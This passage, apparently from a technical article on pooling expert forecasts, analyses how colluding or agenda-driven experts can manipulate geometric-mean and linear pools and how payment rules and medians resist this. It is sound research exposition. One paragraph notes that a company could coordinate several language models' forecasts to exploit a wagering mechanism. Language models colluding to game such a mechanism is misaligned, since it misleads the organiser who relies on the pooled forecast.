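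She can't reconstruct the original forecasts from the joint report either. Two experts who believed 24% and 28% would have the same geometric-mean pool, 25.9%, as the two who believe 5% and 70%. Looking for identical reports won't reliably detect the coordination, because the sceptic and the optimist could file 24% and 28% instead. The panel's pool would still be 22.8%, and the pair's guaranteed gain would fall only from 0.654 to 0.652.

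The joint report also hides which of the two experts is more accurate. If they reported honestly, the optimist would score much higher if AI reaches the milestone, and the sceptic would score higher if it doesn't. With the joint report, they score the same in either case, so their records will be identical however many questions they answer this way. In either outcome, each also scores 0.33 more than the average of their two honest scores, so an organiser who compares average scores will overrate the pair relative to the experts who reported honestly.

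This affects how she sets weights for later questions. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes a way to learn them. After each question resolves, the organiser shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the pool's score, then adjusts them so that none is negative and they add up to one. With enough questions, the pool's average score approaches or exceeds that of the best fixed weights. The guarantee requires a bounded score. On yes/no questions, she can bound the logarithmic score by restricting reports to a range such as 1% to 99%.

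For a geometric-mean pool and the logarithmic score, the adjustment to an expert's weight on a yes/no question is proportional to

(expert's log odds) × (outcome − pooled probability)

where the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If AI reaches the milestone, the second factor is 1 − 0.228 = 0.772. Honest reports give an adjustment of 0.65 for the optimist and −2.27 for the sceptic, before the organiser makes the weights add up to one. With the joint report, both get −0.81. The total for the pair is the same in each case, −1.62, so their combined weight changes as it would have under honest reporting, provided that no weight reaches zero. But the organiser has no grounds for moving weight from one to the other.

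Suppose a long series of honest reports would have led her to cut the sceptic's weight from 0.2 to 0.1 and raise the optimist's from 0.2 to 0.3, leaving the other three at 0.2. If the pair has coordinated throughout, both weights are still 0.2. On a new question, the five believe 5% (the sceptic), 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% (the optimist). Even if everyone reports honestly this time, she publishes 22.8% instead of the 30.2% that the adjusted weights would have given.

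## How far can a coalition push the pooled forecast towards a number it wants?

In principle, a coalition with any positive weight in a geometric-mean pool can move the pooled forecast to any probability between 0% and 100% if its members exaggerate enough. The sceptic at 5% and the optimist at 70% could move the panel's forecast anywhere from 20.0% to 29.9% without risking a loss. A coalition that wants a particular number will go further if reaching it is worth more to the coalition than the reward it expects to give up.

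### The influence formula

Each expert contributes one term to the weighted sum that gives the pool's log odds, so changing one report leaves the other terms as they were. For each member i of a coalition of k experts, let ℓᵢ be the log odds of what he believes, rᵢ the log odds of what he reports and vᵢ his weight in the pool. Subtracting the honest sum from the distorted one removes the outsiders' terms:

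change in the pool's log odds = v₁(r₁ − ℓ₁) + … + vₖ(rₖ − ℓₖ) = V × (members' average shift in log odds)

Here V is the coalition's total weight, and the average weights each member by his share of V. If two experts together hold two fifths of the weight and each raises his log odds by 5, the pool's log odds rise by 2, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4. If the organiser extremises the pool by multiplying its log odds by a factor above one, she multiplies the coalition's effect on the log odds by the same factor.

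Log odds have no maximum or minimum, so a coalition can move the geometric-mean pool any distance. It can move the linear pool only by a limited amount, because probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. If the experts at 40% and 70% both claim to be certain that AI will reach the milestone, they raise the panel's linear pool from 29% to 47%, which is the most they can raise it.

The formula also gives the report that a coalition needs. Let T be the log odds of the number it wants and O the outsiders' average log odds. The members' reports must then have average log odds of

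(T − (1 − V) × O) / V

When V is small, the exaggeration needed is extreme. Suppose a hundred equally weighted experts all believe 20%, and one of them wants the pool to be 50%. He would have to report a probability of "no" below 1 in 10⁵⁹. No practical reporting form would accept such a number, but most would accept 0% or 100%.

### One report of zero

Lee and colleagues use the term "veto effect" for the way a single report of 0% takes the pool to 0%. The lone expert among a hundred can't practically bring the pool to 50%, but he can bring it to 0% this way. Under a linear pool, the same report would lower the forecast only from 20% to 19.8%. A report of 100% takes the pool to 100%, because it gives "no" a probability of 0%.

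A very low report pulls the pool down strongly even if it is above zero, which is sometimes what an organiser wants. In an example of Neyman's, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and the other under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives 0.04% to the bed he checked and 49.98% to each of the others. The geometric-mean pool gives the third bed about 95%, while the linear pool leaves it at 49.98%. The geometric mean does well here because each very low report reflects something the expert knows, but it would give the same result if the experts had made the reports up.

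The veto does the most damage to forecasts of dates, where an expert divides 100% among many periods and may assign 0% to some. Suppose four of five equally weighted experts give a milestone a 10% chance of arriving before 2029, 30% in 2029–2030, 40% in 2031–2035 and 20% later. The fifth gives 0% to the first two periods and 50% to each of the last two. The geometric pool is then 0%, 0%, 63.5% and 36.5%. It puts the chance of arrival before 2031 at zero, although four of the experts put it at 40% and a linear pool would put it at 32%.

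The fifth expert may not be trying to influence the result. His curve may just start in 2031. If he had given each of the two early periods 0.1% instead of zero, the pooled forecast would have given them a combined 17.1%. If another expert had also given zero to everything after 2030, every period would have had a zero from at least one expert, and the pooled forecast would have been undefined.

### What a distorted report costs

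The logarithmic score charges for exaggeration. An expert who believes p and reports x expects to lose

p ln(p/x) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − x))

compared with reporting honestly. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise. If p is above zero and x is zero, it is infinite, so an expert who is paid in full and thinks the event barely possible has every reason not to veto it. An expert who really believes 0% expects to lose nothing by saying so.

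Every strictly proper score has a corresponding measure of the expected loss from a false report. Neyman describes it geometrically. An honest expert's expected score, plotted against his belief, is a curve that bends upwards. The expected loss is the vertical gap at the true belief between this curve and its tangent at the false report. For the quadratic score, the gap is the squared distance between belief and report.

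To see how the loss grows under the logarithmic score, raise the log odds of the report a little at a time. The reward for "yes", ln x, rises at the rate 1 − x, and the reward for "no", ln(1 − x), falls at the rate x. The expected reward therefore changes at the rate

p(1 − x) − (1 − p)x = p − x

Experts lose almost nothing by moving their reports slightly away from their beliefs, but each further step adds a larger loss because the gap between report and belief widens. If an expert with belief p shifts their report by a small δ in log odds, the gap grows from zero to about p(1 − p)δ. The average gap over the shift is half that, and multiplying it by δ gives a total loss of about p(1 − p)δ²/2.

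Now let k of n equally weighted experts share the belief p and try to move the pool's log odds by D. By the influence formula, each must shift by nD/k. Their total expected loss is about

k × p(1 − p)(nD/k)²/2 = p(1 − p)n²D²/(2k)

For the same shift in the pool, doubling the coalition halves its total loss and cuts each member's loss to a quarter. In a panel of 20 whose pool is at 20%, four members who also believe 20% would each have to report 29.2% to raise the pool to 21.6%, a change of 0.1 in log odds. The formula gives a total loss of 0.08, compared with the exact figure of 0.088. With eight members, each needs to report only 24.3%, and the total loss falls to about 0.04.

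By the same formula, hiring more experts is a good defence against a coalition of fixed size, such as a few determined people, because doubling the panel quadruples the coalition's total cost. It is no defence against an opinion that a fixed fraction of the profession wants to promote, because the coalition then grows with the panel and keeps the same share of the weight, which leaves the cost per member unchanged.

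### Why pushing towards zero is cheap

The approximation fails for large shifts, and how it fails depends on whether the expert pushes the forecast up or down. An expert who believes p and reports a lower probability x loses p − x in expected score for each further unit of log odds, which never exceeds p. If the expert pushes up instead, the loss per unit is x − p, which can approach 1 − p. The sceptic at 5% therefore loses at most 0.05 per unit when pushing down, but close to 0.95 per unit when pushing far up.

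Suppose he reports one in a million. His log odds fall from −2.94 to −13.82, a shift of −10.87. With a fifth of the weight, he lowers the pool's log odds by 2.17, and the forecast drops from 22.8% to 3.3%. His expected loss is

0.05 × ln(0.05/0.000001) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.999999) = 0.541 − 0.049 = 0.49

If he moved the same distance upwards, he would report 99.96% and raise the pooled forecast to 72.3%, but he would expect to lose 7.33, about fifteen times as much. The optimist who believes the probability is 70% would expect to lose 9.06 by reporting one in a million. People who already think the event unlikely expect to lose little by pushing the pooled forecast down, and they are also the most likely to want a low number.

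Recruiting allies reduces the loss much less for a push of this size. If two experts in a panel of five believed 5% and shared the push, their total loss would be 0.44 instead of 0.49, because the loss per unit of push has nearly levelled off.

Pushing the forecast up is harder than pushing it down. Suppose the experts at 40% and 70% want the panel's forecast to reach 50%, where the log odds are zero. The other three experts' log odds add up to −6.53, so the pair must contribute +6.53, or 3.26 each, which requires both to report 96.3%. By their own beliefs, the expert at 40% expects to lose 1.32 in log score and the expert at 70% expects to lose 0.41, a total of 1.73.

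| | 5% expert reports one in a million | 40% and 70% experts both report 96.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled forecast | 22.8% to 3.3% | 22.8% to 50% |
| Expected loss | 0.49 | 1.73 |
| Change in total reward if milestone reached | −10.82 | +1.20 |
| Change in total reward if not reached | +0.05 | −4.89 |

The pair could also reach 50% with unequal reports. Raising a report's log odds increases that expert's expected loss at a rate of x − p, the gap between report and belief, so the sum of their expected losses is lowest when both exaggerate by the same number of percentage points. Reports of 69.7% and 99.7% do this and reduce the sum to 1.29. But the reduction comes from what is in effect a bet between two people who disagree about the milestone. Whether or not the milestone is reached, the pair's combined reward would be 0.29 lower than if both filed 96.3%. They would do better to both file 96.3%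 and bet with each other directly.

The last two rows of the table show why it is hard to catch manipulators by their scores. The sceptic believes there is a 95% chance that AI won't reach the milestone, in which case his one-in-a-million forecast will score slightly better than an honest one would have. The organiser would need to see many such questions resolve before his scores were noticeably worse than if he had been honest.

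### When the attack pays

A coalition gains from an attack when the benefit of changing the forecast exceeds the reward it expects to lose. At $100 per unit of score, the sceptic's attack costs him $49 and the pair's costs them $173. A company or a campaign group might gain far more than that from a forecast that influenced regulation. *Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a health agency that buys flu vaccine according to a forecast of the coming season. A vaccine manufacturer that takes part in the forecast can earn a good score by reporting honestly, or sell more vaccine by pushing the forecast up.

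The organiser can deter an agenda-driven coalition by increasing the payment per unit, which makes distortion more expensive. At $10,000 per unit, the sceptic would expect to lose $4,900. But the rewards for profit-seeking coordination grow in the same proportion, so the surplus that the sceptic and the optimist can collect with a joint report would rise from $65 to about $6,500.

A coalition may not need to move the forecast far if a decision depends on a threshold. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if the chance of rain is above some threshold. Her weather forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall. He only needs to get her past the threshold, and gains nothing from a more extreme report. If a government had promised to act once the panel's forecast reached 25%, the optimist could bring it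 there alone by reporting 80.9% instead of 70%. His expected loss would be 0.034, or $3.40.

Boutilier argues that in such cases an expert who pushes the forecast from just below the decision maker's threshold to just above it does her little harm, because she is indifferent between the two decisions at the threshold. This holds only if the threshold is her actual point of indifference, and a round figure such as 25% in a policy document may not be.

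He also proposes subtracting from the expert's reward whatever the expert gains from the decision that his report brings about. The expert then has no reason to prefer one decision to another, and an ordinary strictly proper score keeps him honest. If the organiser knows each decision's value to the expert only to within some margin, the expert can gain at most twice that margin by misreporting. However, an expert whose interests conflict with the organiser's may need a large payment before he agrees to take part. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, object that the method requires knowing the expert's interests and being able to compensate him for them. No realistic score would deter a manipulator to whom profit and loss don't matter, such as their example of an assistant professor facing a tenure decision who wants a market to predict many citations for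 his paper.

Experts can have a reason to misreport even without an outside stake. In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) study people who share the same tastes, disagree only about probabilities, and must choose one investment portfolio based on their pooled beliefs. Each has a reason to misreport so that the shared decision moves towards his own view. On the AI panel, a sceptic who sincerely thought that the public should hear "5%" could bring the pool to 5% by reporting a probability of about one in 107,000, at an expected loss of 0.38. An equally sincere optimist could bring it to 70% by giving "no" a probability of one in 71,000, at an expected loss of 2.74. If both did this without allowing for each other, the organiser would publish 29.3%, which neither wanted, and she could not tell that the two most extreme reports had largely cancelled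 out.

### When the score is no deterrent

If nobody pays experts for their forecasts, their expected financial loss from misreporting is zero, so any benefit makes an attack worthwhile. An unpaid expert may still care about his public record if somebody keeps one.

Delay also weakens the deterrent, because the coalition benefits when the organiser publishes the forecast but is scored only when the question resolves. If that takes 15 years and the sceptic discounts future income at 5% a year, his $49 loss is equivalent to losing about $24 today. He may also doubt that the organiser will still be around to settle payments. Neyman notes that for some questions, such as how much the Earth will warm over the 21st century, the organiser has no outcome to score against when she needs the forecasts.

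Paying experts by the logarithmic score also does less to deter manipulation if the organiser can't collect large losses. Suppose she gives each expert a fee of $500 plus $100 per unit of score, and never asks for money back. An honest sceptic keeps $200 if AI reaches the milestone. If he has reported one in a million, he owes her $882 under the formula, but in practice he just receives nothing. This limit on his losses reduces the expected cost of the attack from $49 to about $5. A report of exactly 0% would have an infinite expected cost if she could collect every loss. With the limit, it also costs about $5, and it forces the pooled forecast to 0%.

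### A panel that reports only once

In a prediction market, other people can profit by correcting a distorted price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) models prices after an attempted manipulation and predicts that later trades will partly undo it, although some of the effect can last. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory market, run by Hanson and others, in which half of the traders earned a bonus for higher prices. Those traders tried to push prices up, but the others accepted trades at lower prices and the market stayed as accurate as before. Chen and colleagues also report that a party emailed its members before the 1999 Berlin state election, urging them to buy its contracts, but this moved the price only temporarily.

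Participants can best correct for manipulation when they know who has a reason to mislead them. In Chen and colleagues' model, two participants trade once each in a market based on the logarithmic score, and the first gains from a higher final probability. If the second knows this, in many cases the first can make a costly trade that reveals what she knows, and the final price reflects all the information. If the second is unsure whether she has this incentive, and it would be large if she did, he can no longer rely on her trades and some of the information is lost.

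Huang and Shoham point out that a manipulator who trades last and doesn't care about his losses will push the price as far as he can, because nobody is left to respond. They suggest limiting how much the price can change in each round. In their simulations, honest traders usually finish revealing what they know while the manipulator is still pushing the price, so the organiser can stop the market at that point.

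On a panel that reports once, every expert is in the same position as that last trader. The others file their forecasts without seeing his and can't revise them afterwards. Only the organiser can respond, and if she has committed to a fixed formula and weights, she publishes 3.3%.

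## Can a different payment rule make collusion unprofitable?

An organiser can choose a payment rule under which no coalition can guarantee itself a gain. But the known rules of this kind have serious drawbacks, and the best of them suits the linear pool much better than the geometric-mean pool. Switching from one ordinary strictly proper score to another doesn't help, because they all permit arbitrage on yes/no questions. The organiser has to make each expert's reward also depend on the other experts' reports.

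### Paying experts relative to one another

An obvious idea is to pay experts for beating the average. In the version that Chun and Shachter analyse, each expert places a wager and receives

wager × (own score − average score of all experts, weighted by wagers)

With equal wagers, this is a rule Kilgour and Gerchak proposed in 2004. The rewards always add up to zero, so the organiser pays nothing. An expert acting alone still does best by reporting honestly.

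When a coalition raises its members' scores, it also raises the average to which the organiser compares them. Chun and Shachter prove that the fraction of its ordinary surplus the coalition keeps equals the share of the wagers made by non-members. With equal wagers, the sceptic at 5% and the optimist at 70% hold two fifths of the total, so they keep 60% of their 0.65, or 0.39, and the other three experts lose 0.13 each. If the pair recruited the expert at 10%, the coalition's gain would fall to 0.29, and if all five experts joined, it would be zero because nobody would be left to pay. The rule shrinks the gain by the same factor in both outcomes, so the report that maximises the pair's guaranteed gain is still 25.9% and the geometric-mean pool still doesn't move.

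In a large panel of interchangeable experts with equal wagers, the ordinary surplus grows in proportion to the coalition's size. The coalition then keeps an amount proportional to its share of the wagers times the outsiders' share, and this product is greatest when each share is one half. A coalition with a tenth of the wagers collects 36% as much as one with half, though it earns more per member. Chun and Shachter add that outsiders who must fund these gains have less reason to take part.

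Neyman and Roughgarden note that a participant can exploit this rule alone, making a riskless profit by reporting an aggregate of the others' reports. Someone who knew nothing about AI but had seen the panel's five forecasts could join as a sixth member, report 22.8% and earn 0.13 whatever happened.

Recent work on such rules has focused on arbitrage by a single participant. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, design payments for language models that each submit a forecast and a wager, which sets the forecast's weight in the pool. They compare each model's score with a baseline computed only from the other models' reports, and subtract a charge that rises with the wager. A model's best wager is then proportional to its expected advantage over the baseline. One of their two versions rules out arbitrage, but they define arbitrage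 as a sure profit for a single participant, which doesn't cover a company that enters several models and coordinates their forecasts.

Prediction markets can use Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, which is another way to pay participants relative to one another. People report in turn, and each receives the score of their own report minus that of the previous report. Chun and Shachter prove that a coalition collects its full surplus if an outsider reports immediately before each member and the outsiders' reports don't depend on the members' reports. The members then can't change the amounts subtracted from their scores, so the sceptic and the optimist gain 0.65, largely at the expense of whoever reports after them.

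Chun and Shachter call these conditions "rather strong". In a real market, a trader who saw the sceptic's 25.9% might revise her own forecast. If the optimist reports immediately after the sceptic, the sceptic's score cancels out of their total, leaving the optimist's score minus the score of the outsider who reported before them. The pair then has no arbitrage, because no report scores higher than the optimist's honest one in both outcomes.

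### A rule for reports away from 0% and 100%

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment rule could prevent arbitrage. In 2020 Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, found one that does so as long as nobody reports a probability too close to 0% or 100%. For a panel of n experts, let D be the sum of all their reports minus n/2, so that D is zero when the reports average 50%. An expert who reports r receives

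D^k + k(x − r)D^(k−1)

where x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and k is an even number that the organiser chooses.

Under this rule, a coalition's total reward depends on its members' reports only through their sum. If all reports lie between ε and 1 − ε, and k is greater than (n + 2)/(2ε), then raising the sum always increases the coalition's reward when the answer is "yes" and reduces it when the answer is "no". Lowering the sum has the opposite effects, so no change to the sum can increase the reward in both outcomes.

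Outside those limits the guarantee can fail. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, three experts report 0% and two report 98%. With k = 2, the two who reported 98% can both switch to 97%. Each then earns 1.40 instead of 1.35 if the answer is "no", and 0.28 instead of 0.27 if it is "yes".

The exponent makes the rule impractical. For five experts and reports between 10% and 90%, k must exceed 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could reach about 10¹³. With limits of 1% and 99%, which they note the prediction market PredictIt sets for its prices, k would have to exceed 350. The organiser can divide every payment by a large constant, but a panel whose average is near 50% would then receive almost nothing. If five experts average 52%, D is 0.1, and with k = 36 the payments are about 10⁻³⁴ even before she divides them.

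The rule also fails to pay accurate experts more than inaccurate ones. The difference between two experts' rewards is k × D^(k−1) times the difference between their reports, which does not depend on the outcome x. When the average report is below 50%, the expert with the higher report earns more. On the AI panel, the optimist would therefore earn more than the sceptic even if AI did not reach the milestone. The rule is still strictly proper, because each expert, given the others' reports, maximises his own expected reward by reporting honestly.

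Freeman and colleagues also consider rules that are proper but not strictly proper. One such rule pays a fixed prize to every expert who gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. A coalition that moves a report across the 50% line gains a prize in one outcome and loses it in the other, so it has no arbitrage. But an expert who believes 5% could report any number below 50% and expect the same payment. To reward precision, Freeman and colleagues add a payment to everyone equal to the median report's score. No other strategy then does better than honesty in any situation, and each does worse in some, because any expert's report might turn out to be the median.

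They consider these combined rules practical, but under them a single expert can still shift a geometric-mean pool a lot. If the sceptic knows that the other four will all report more than 5%, he knows that his own report won't be the median, so he can report one in a million at no cost and bring the pool down to 3.3%.

### A contract that rules out arbitrage

Neyman and Roughgarden answered Chun and Shachter's question in 2021 with a payment rule that is strictly proper and prevents arbitrage for every possible set of reports. With m experts, each receives

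S(own report) − (m − 1)² × S(average of the others' reports) + α × (average probability that the others gave to what happened)

S is the quadratic score, and α must be below zero or at least 2(m − 1)²n, where n is the number of possible outcomes. An expert can influence only the first term, an ordinary quadratic score, so an expert acting alone should report honestly. The second term pays him more when his colleagues' average forecast is poor. When α is negative, the third term deducts a small amount if his colleagues gave a high probability to the outcome that occurred.

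A simpler version is enough for a panel of two. Each expert can receive his own score minus the other's, so their total is zero whatever they report. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that this works with any strictly proper score, including the logarithmic one. With three or more experts, the organiser must also guard against coalitions that contain only part of the panel, and the factor of (m − 1)² provides most of that protection.

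To see how, take a yes/no question and let e be an expert's error, meaning the probability that he gave to the answer that turned out to be wrong. His quadratic score is −2e². If E is the sum of everyone's errors, his colleagues' average error is (E − e)/(m − 1). Squaring it produces (m − 1)² in the denominator, which the factor in the contract cancels. The first two terms therefore come to

−2e² + 2(E − e)² = 2E² − 4Ee

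The reward no longer includes the square of the expert's own error. Adding the rewards of k coalition members gives 2kE² − 4EC, where C is the sum of the members' errors. The α terms also depend only on these sums. With the outsiders' reports fixed, the coalition's total reward therefore depends only on its average report, so the members gain nothing by making their reports more alike while keeping the same average.

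The coalition could still try changing its average. If O is the sum of the outsiders' errors, the coalition's total changes with C at the rate

4(k − 1)O + 4(k − 2)C − α(k − 1)/(m − 1)

For any coalition of at least two, this is positive when α is negative, so the coalition earns more when its members are more wrong. If they raise their average forecast, their error falls if the answer is "yes", which reduces their total. If they lower it, the same happens if the answer is "no". Either way they do worse in one of the two outcomes, so they have no arbitrage.

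With α = 0 the rate can be zero, for example for a coalition of two when every outsider has put 100% on the right answer. The α term removes such exceptions. Large positive values of α work in the opposite direction, so the coalition's total falls as its error grows. But unlike negative values, they also give the α term so much weight that a less accurate expert usually earns more than a more accurate one, because his colleagues are more accurate.

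The three rain forecasters at 40%, 50% and 90% provide a test. With m = 3 the factor is 4, and α can be −1. If it rains, the expert at 90% scores −0.02 for his own report. His colleagues' average of 45% scores −0.605, which adds 2.42 to his reward, and the last term subtracts 0.45, leaving him with 1.95. The totals for all three are:

| | Total if it rains | Total if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score, honest reports | −1.24 | −2.44 |
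| Quadratic score, all file 60% | −0.96 | −2.16 |
| Contract, honest reports | 1.08 | 5.28 |
| Contract, all file 60% | 1.08 | 5.28 |
| Contract, all file 61% | 0.91 | 5.53 |

Under the quadratic score, reporting 60% gains the group 0.28 whether or not it rains. (The earlier figure of 0.14 used a scale half as large.) Under the contract, the same report gains them nothing, and raising their average to 61% loses them money if it rains.

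### Gains that every member expects

The last row of the table also shows a weakness, because forecasters who overstate the chance of rain earn more if it stays dry, and those confident of dry weather may like that bet. A payment rule permits expected arbitrage if some coalition can misreport in a way that every member expects, based on his own belief, to increase the coalition's total payment. Neyman and Roughgarden acknowledge that their contract permits this for panels of more than two forecasters.

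Neyman gives an example in which three forecasters are certain that it will rain and α is very close to zero. If they all report a 100% chance of rain, each earns about zero. If they all report a 0% chance instead, each expects to earn 6. This isn't arbitrage, because the false reports would leave them worse off if the day were dry.

Experts who disagree can also expect to gain by colluding. If experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90% all report 0%, their total payment under the contract in the table is 18 if it rains and −3 if it doesn't. The expert at 40% expects a total of 5.4 from these reports, compared with 3.6 from honest ones. The expert at 90% expects 15.9 instead of 1.5.

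On the AI panel, the four experts between 5% and 40% all think the milestone unlikely. With α close to zero, each of them expects the group to earn more if all four report 99%. Even the expert at 40% expects their total to rise from about 29 to 60. The geometric-mean pool would jump from 22.8% to 97.9%, although none of the four wanted to influence it. An ordinary strictly proper score doesn't create this incentive, because if a coalition's joint report were higher than every member's belief, every member would expect the group to earn more by lowering it.

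Neyman also asks whether a proper rule could prevent what he calls redistributional arbitrage, in which the members misreport and then share the proceeds so that each expects to gain. He proves that any rule open to expected arbitrage is also open to redistributional arbitrage. No rule can prevent redistributional arbitrage as he literally defines it, because the definition also covers two experts who report honestly and bet with each other on the outcome.

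### Random pairs and rings

Jack Edwards claims to have solved the problem of expected arbitrage in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*. He proposes two rules that use chance to stop experts coordinating in advance. Under "scoring pairs", the organiser pairs the experts at random and pays each his own quadratic score minus his partner's. Under "scoring rings", she arranges them in a random circle and pays each his own score minus that of the expert before him. Both rules are strictly proper. The rewards add up to zero in a ring, and also in pairs if the number of experts is even.

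Edwards's proof for scoring pairs covers only two experts whom the organiser has matched with each other, and experts can still profit by colluding before the matching. Suppose a sixth expert joins the AI panel, and the sceptic and the optimist agree beforehand to report 37.5%, which gives them the largest guaranteed surplus under the quadratic score. With probability one fifth, the organiser matches them with each other and their total is zero, as it would have been with honest reports. Otherwise, she matches each of them with an outsider, and they collect the whole quadratic surplus of 0.42, whether or not AI reaches the milestone.

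He argues that a coalition in a scoring ring must occupy consecutive places, because each report affects only the expert who files it and the next one in the circle. But experts can agree on a joint report before the organiser draws the order. In a ring of five, two colluders have an even chance of not being neighbours, in which case they again collect the full surplus. If they are neighbours, their gain depends on the outcome and on which of them comes second.

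Averaged over all possible orders, a member's reward is his own score minus his colleagues' average score, because the expert before him is equally likely to be any of the m − 1 others. This is m/(m − 1) times the reward under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule. By Chun and Shachter's theorem, a coalition of k members who disagree therefore keeps (m − k)/(m − 1) of its surplus on average. The sceptic and the optimist keep three quarters of 0.42, or 0.32, in both outcomes. Only a coalition of the whole panel gains nothing. The random order makes the profit on a single question less certain, but the pair can expect it to accumulate over many questions.

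Edwards's preprint therefore leaves open whether a strictly proper rule can prevent expected arbitrage in a panel of three or more. A negative result from a different setting suggests that strong protection against collusion may be hard to obtain. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) considers a source that reports a value to a network and may collude with some of the observers who check it. It concludes that a mechanism essentially cannot be both strictly truthful and resistant to such collusion. This requirement is stricter than the absence of arbitrage, since the source must strictly prefer the truth whatever it and the observers have agreed to report. The paper also notes that colluders can commit themselves through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Experts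 who did this would not need to trust one another to make side payments.

### Using the contract with a geometric-mean pool

Neyman and Roughgarden's contract has another disadvantage for an organiser who pools by the geometric mean. A coalition's total reward depends only on its average report, so its members can change their individual reports at no cost to the group if they keep the same average. This doesn't affect an equally weighted linear pool, but it can move a geometric-mean pool a long way. If the sceptic and the optimist filed 0% and 75% instead of 5% and 70%, their average would still be 37.5% and their total reward would be the same in either outcome, but the pooled forecast would be 0%. If they each filed 37.5%, they could raise it to 26.9%. A coalition with an agenda could choose any pooled forecast in between without reducing its total reward.

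An organiser committed to the geometric mean may therefore do better to accept some arbitrage and pay experts by the logarithmic score. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* recommends matching the score to the pooling method, and the logarithmic score matches the geometric mean. This score also deters reports of 0%. The contract makes more sense with a linear pool, especially if the organiser wants to see how much her experts disagree and doubts that they would gamble together on an extreme report.

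The contract also does little to deter a single expert with an outside motive, because it penalises exaggeration near 0% only as much as the quadratic score does. At $100 per unit, the sceptic's one-in-a-million report would cost him an expected 50 cents, compared with $49 under the logarithmic score. The organiser would have to pay about $9,800 per unit to restore the $49 expected penalty. On a panel of five, each expert's reward can vary by about 34 units, mostly because of colleagues' errors, so at that rate each expert's payment could vary by about $330,000.

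## Is any pooling rule proof against strategic reports?

For a yes/no question, the median is strategyproof, meaning that no expert can bring the pooled forecast closer to the one they want by misreporting. The linear pool and the geometric-mean pool are not strategyproof. With three or more outcomes, whether a strategyproof rule exists depends on how closeness is measured and what else the organiser requires of the pool. The experts in this section care about the published forecast rather than their scores, as they might on an unpaid panel.

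### Why averaging invites exaggeration

If all five experts on the panel report honestly, the geometric-mean pool is 22.8%. The expert who believes 40% can raise it to exactly 40% by reporting 97.5% instead. He can also bring the linear pool to 40% by reporting 95%. He cannot raise the median, because any report above 20% leaves it at 20%.

The other experts can exaggerate too. Chambers and colleagues analyze a group that invests according to its linear pool, where each member wants the pool to match his own belief. With two members, each does best by reporting twice his own belief minus the other's report, capped at 0% and 100%. If they believe 20% and 40%, the first reports 0% and the second 80%, so the pool is 40% instead of the 30% that honest reports would give. If they believe 5% and 70%, they report 0% and 100%, and the pool is 50%.

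For a yes/no question and n members, the pool ends up at the median of their true beliefs and the n − 1 fixed values 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n, known as phantom voters. For the AI panel, the phantom voters are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the median of all nine numbers is 40%. The experts at 5%, 10% and 20% report 0%, the other two report 100%, and the organiser publishes 40% instead of 29%, the average of their true beliefs. The model assumes that the experts know one another's beliefs but the organiser does not.

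The same reasoning applies to the geometric-mean pool, but only if the organiser limits how extreme reports can be. Without limits, the process never settles, because any two experts who disagree can each move the pool to their own number. If reports must lie between 1% and 99%, experts whose beliefs are below the pool report 1%, those above it report 99%, and the panel settles at 28.5%. With limits of one in a million at either end, the experts at 5% and 10% cancel out those at 40% and 70%, and the expert at 20% can then bring the pool to that figure by reporting about 0.1%. With an odd number of experts and wide enough limits, the geometric-mean pool of fully strategic reports is therefore the median of the true beliefs.

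### Medians for yes/no questions

Pooling by the median removes the reason to exaggerate. An expert who wants a higher number already has his report above the median, so raising his report changes nothing, and lowering it far enough would pull the median down. This argument assumes only that, of two published numbers on the same side of his own belief, each expert prefers the nearer one.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the strategyproof rules that treat all experts alike are exactly those that take the median of the experts' reports and a set of phantom voters, whose reports are fixed in advance. Laraki and Varloot (2021) build on this result in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*. If the rule must also return any forecast on which everyone agrees, an organiser with five experts has four phantoms to place. Placing two at 0% and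 two at 100% gives the ordinary median. Placing all four at a historical base rate, say 15%, gives 15% unless all five experts are on the same side of it, when the rule picks the report nearest to 15%.

With phantoms at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the panel's result is 40%, the same as under the linear pool when experts exaggerate. An organiser who announced this rule would get honest reports instead of reports of 0% and 100%.

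With an even number of experts, the usual practice is to publish the average of the two middle reports. If these are 20% and 40%, the result is 30%, and the expert at 40% can raise it by reporting a higher number. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, mention always choosing the lower of the two as one way to break the tie. This makes the rule strategyproof but favours low numbers.

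The median also resists groups whose members want only to bring the forecast closer to their beliefs. It rises only if someone at or below it reports a higher number, which moves the result away from that person's own belief. But side payments can persuade someone to do this, which is how the profit-seeking pair at 5% and 70% moved the median to 25.9%.

### Three or more outcomes

Taking a separate median for each quantity can produce inconsistent figures. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's forecast of total output is the product of the other two. The median forecasts are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply total output of €2,756 billion, but the median forecast of total output is €2,900 billion.

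Probabilities have the same problem. Suppose three experts divide 100% among outcomes A, B and C as follows:

| | A | B | C | Ratio A:B | Ratio B:C | Ratio A:C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
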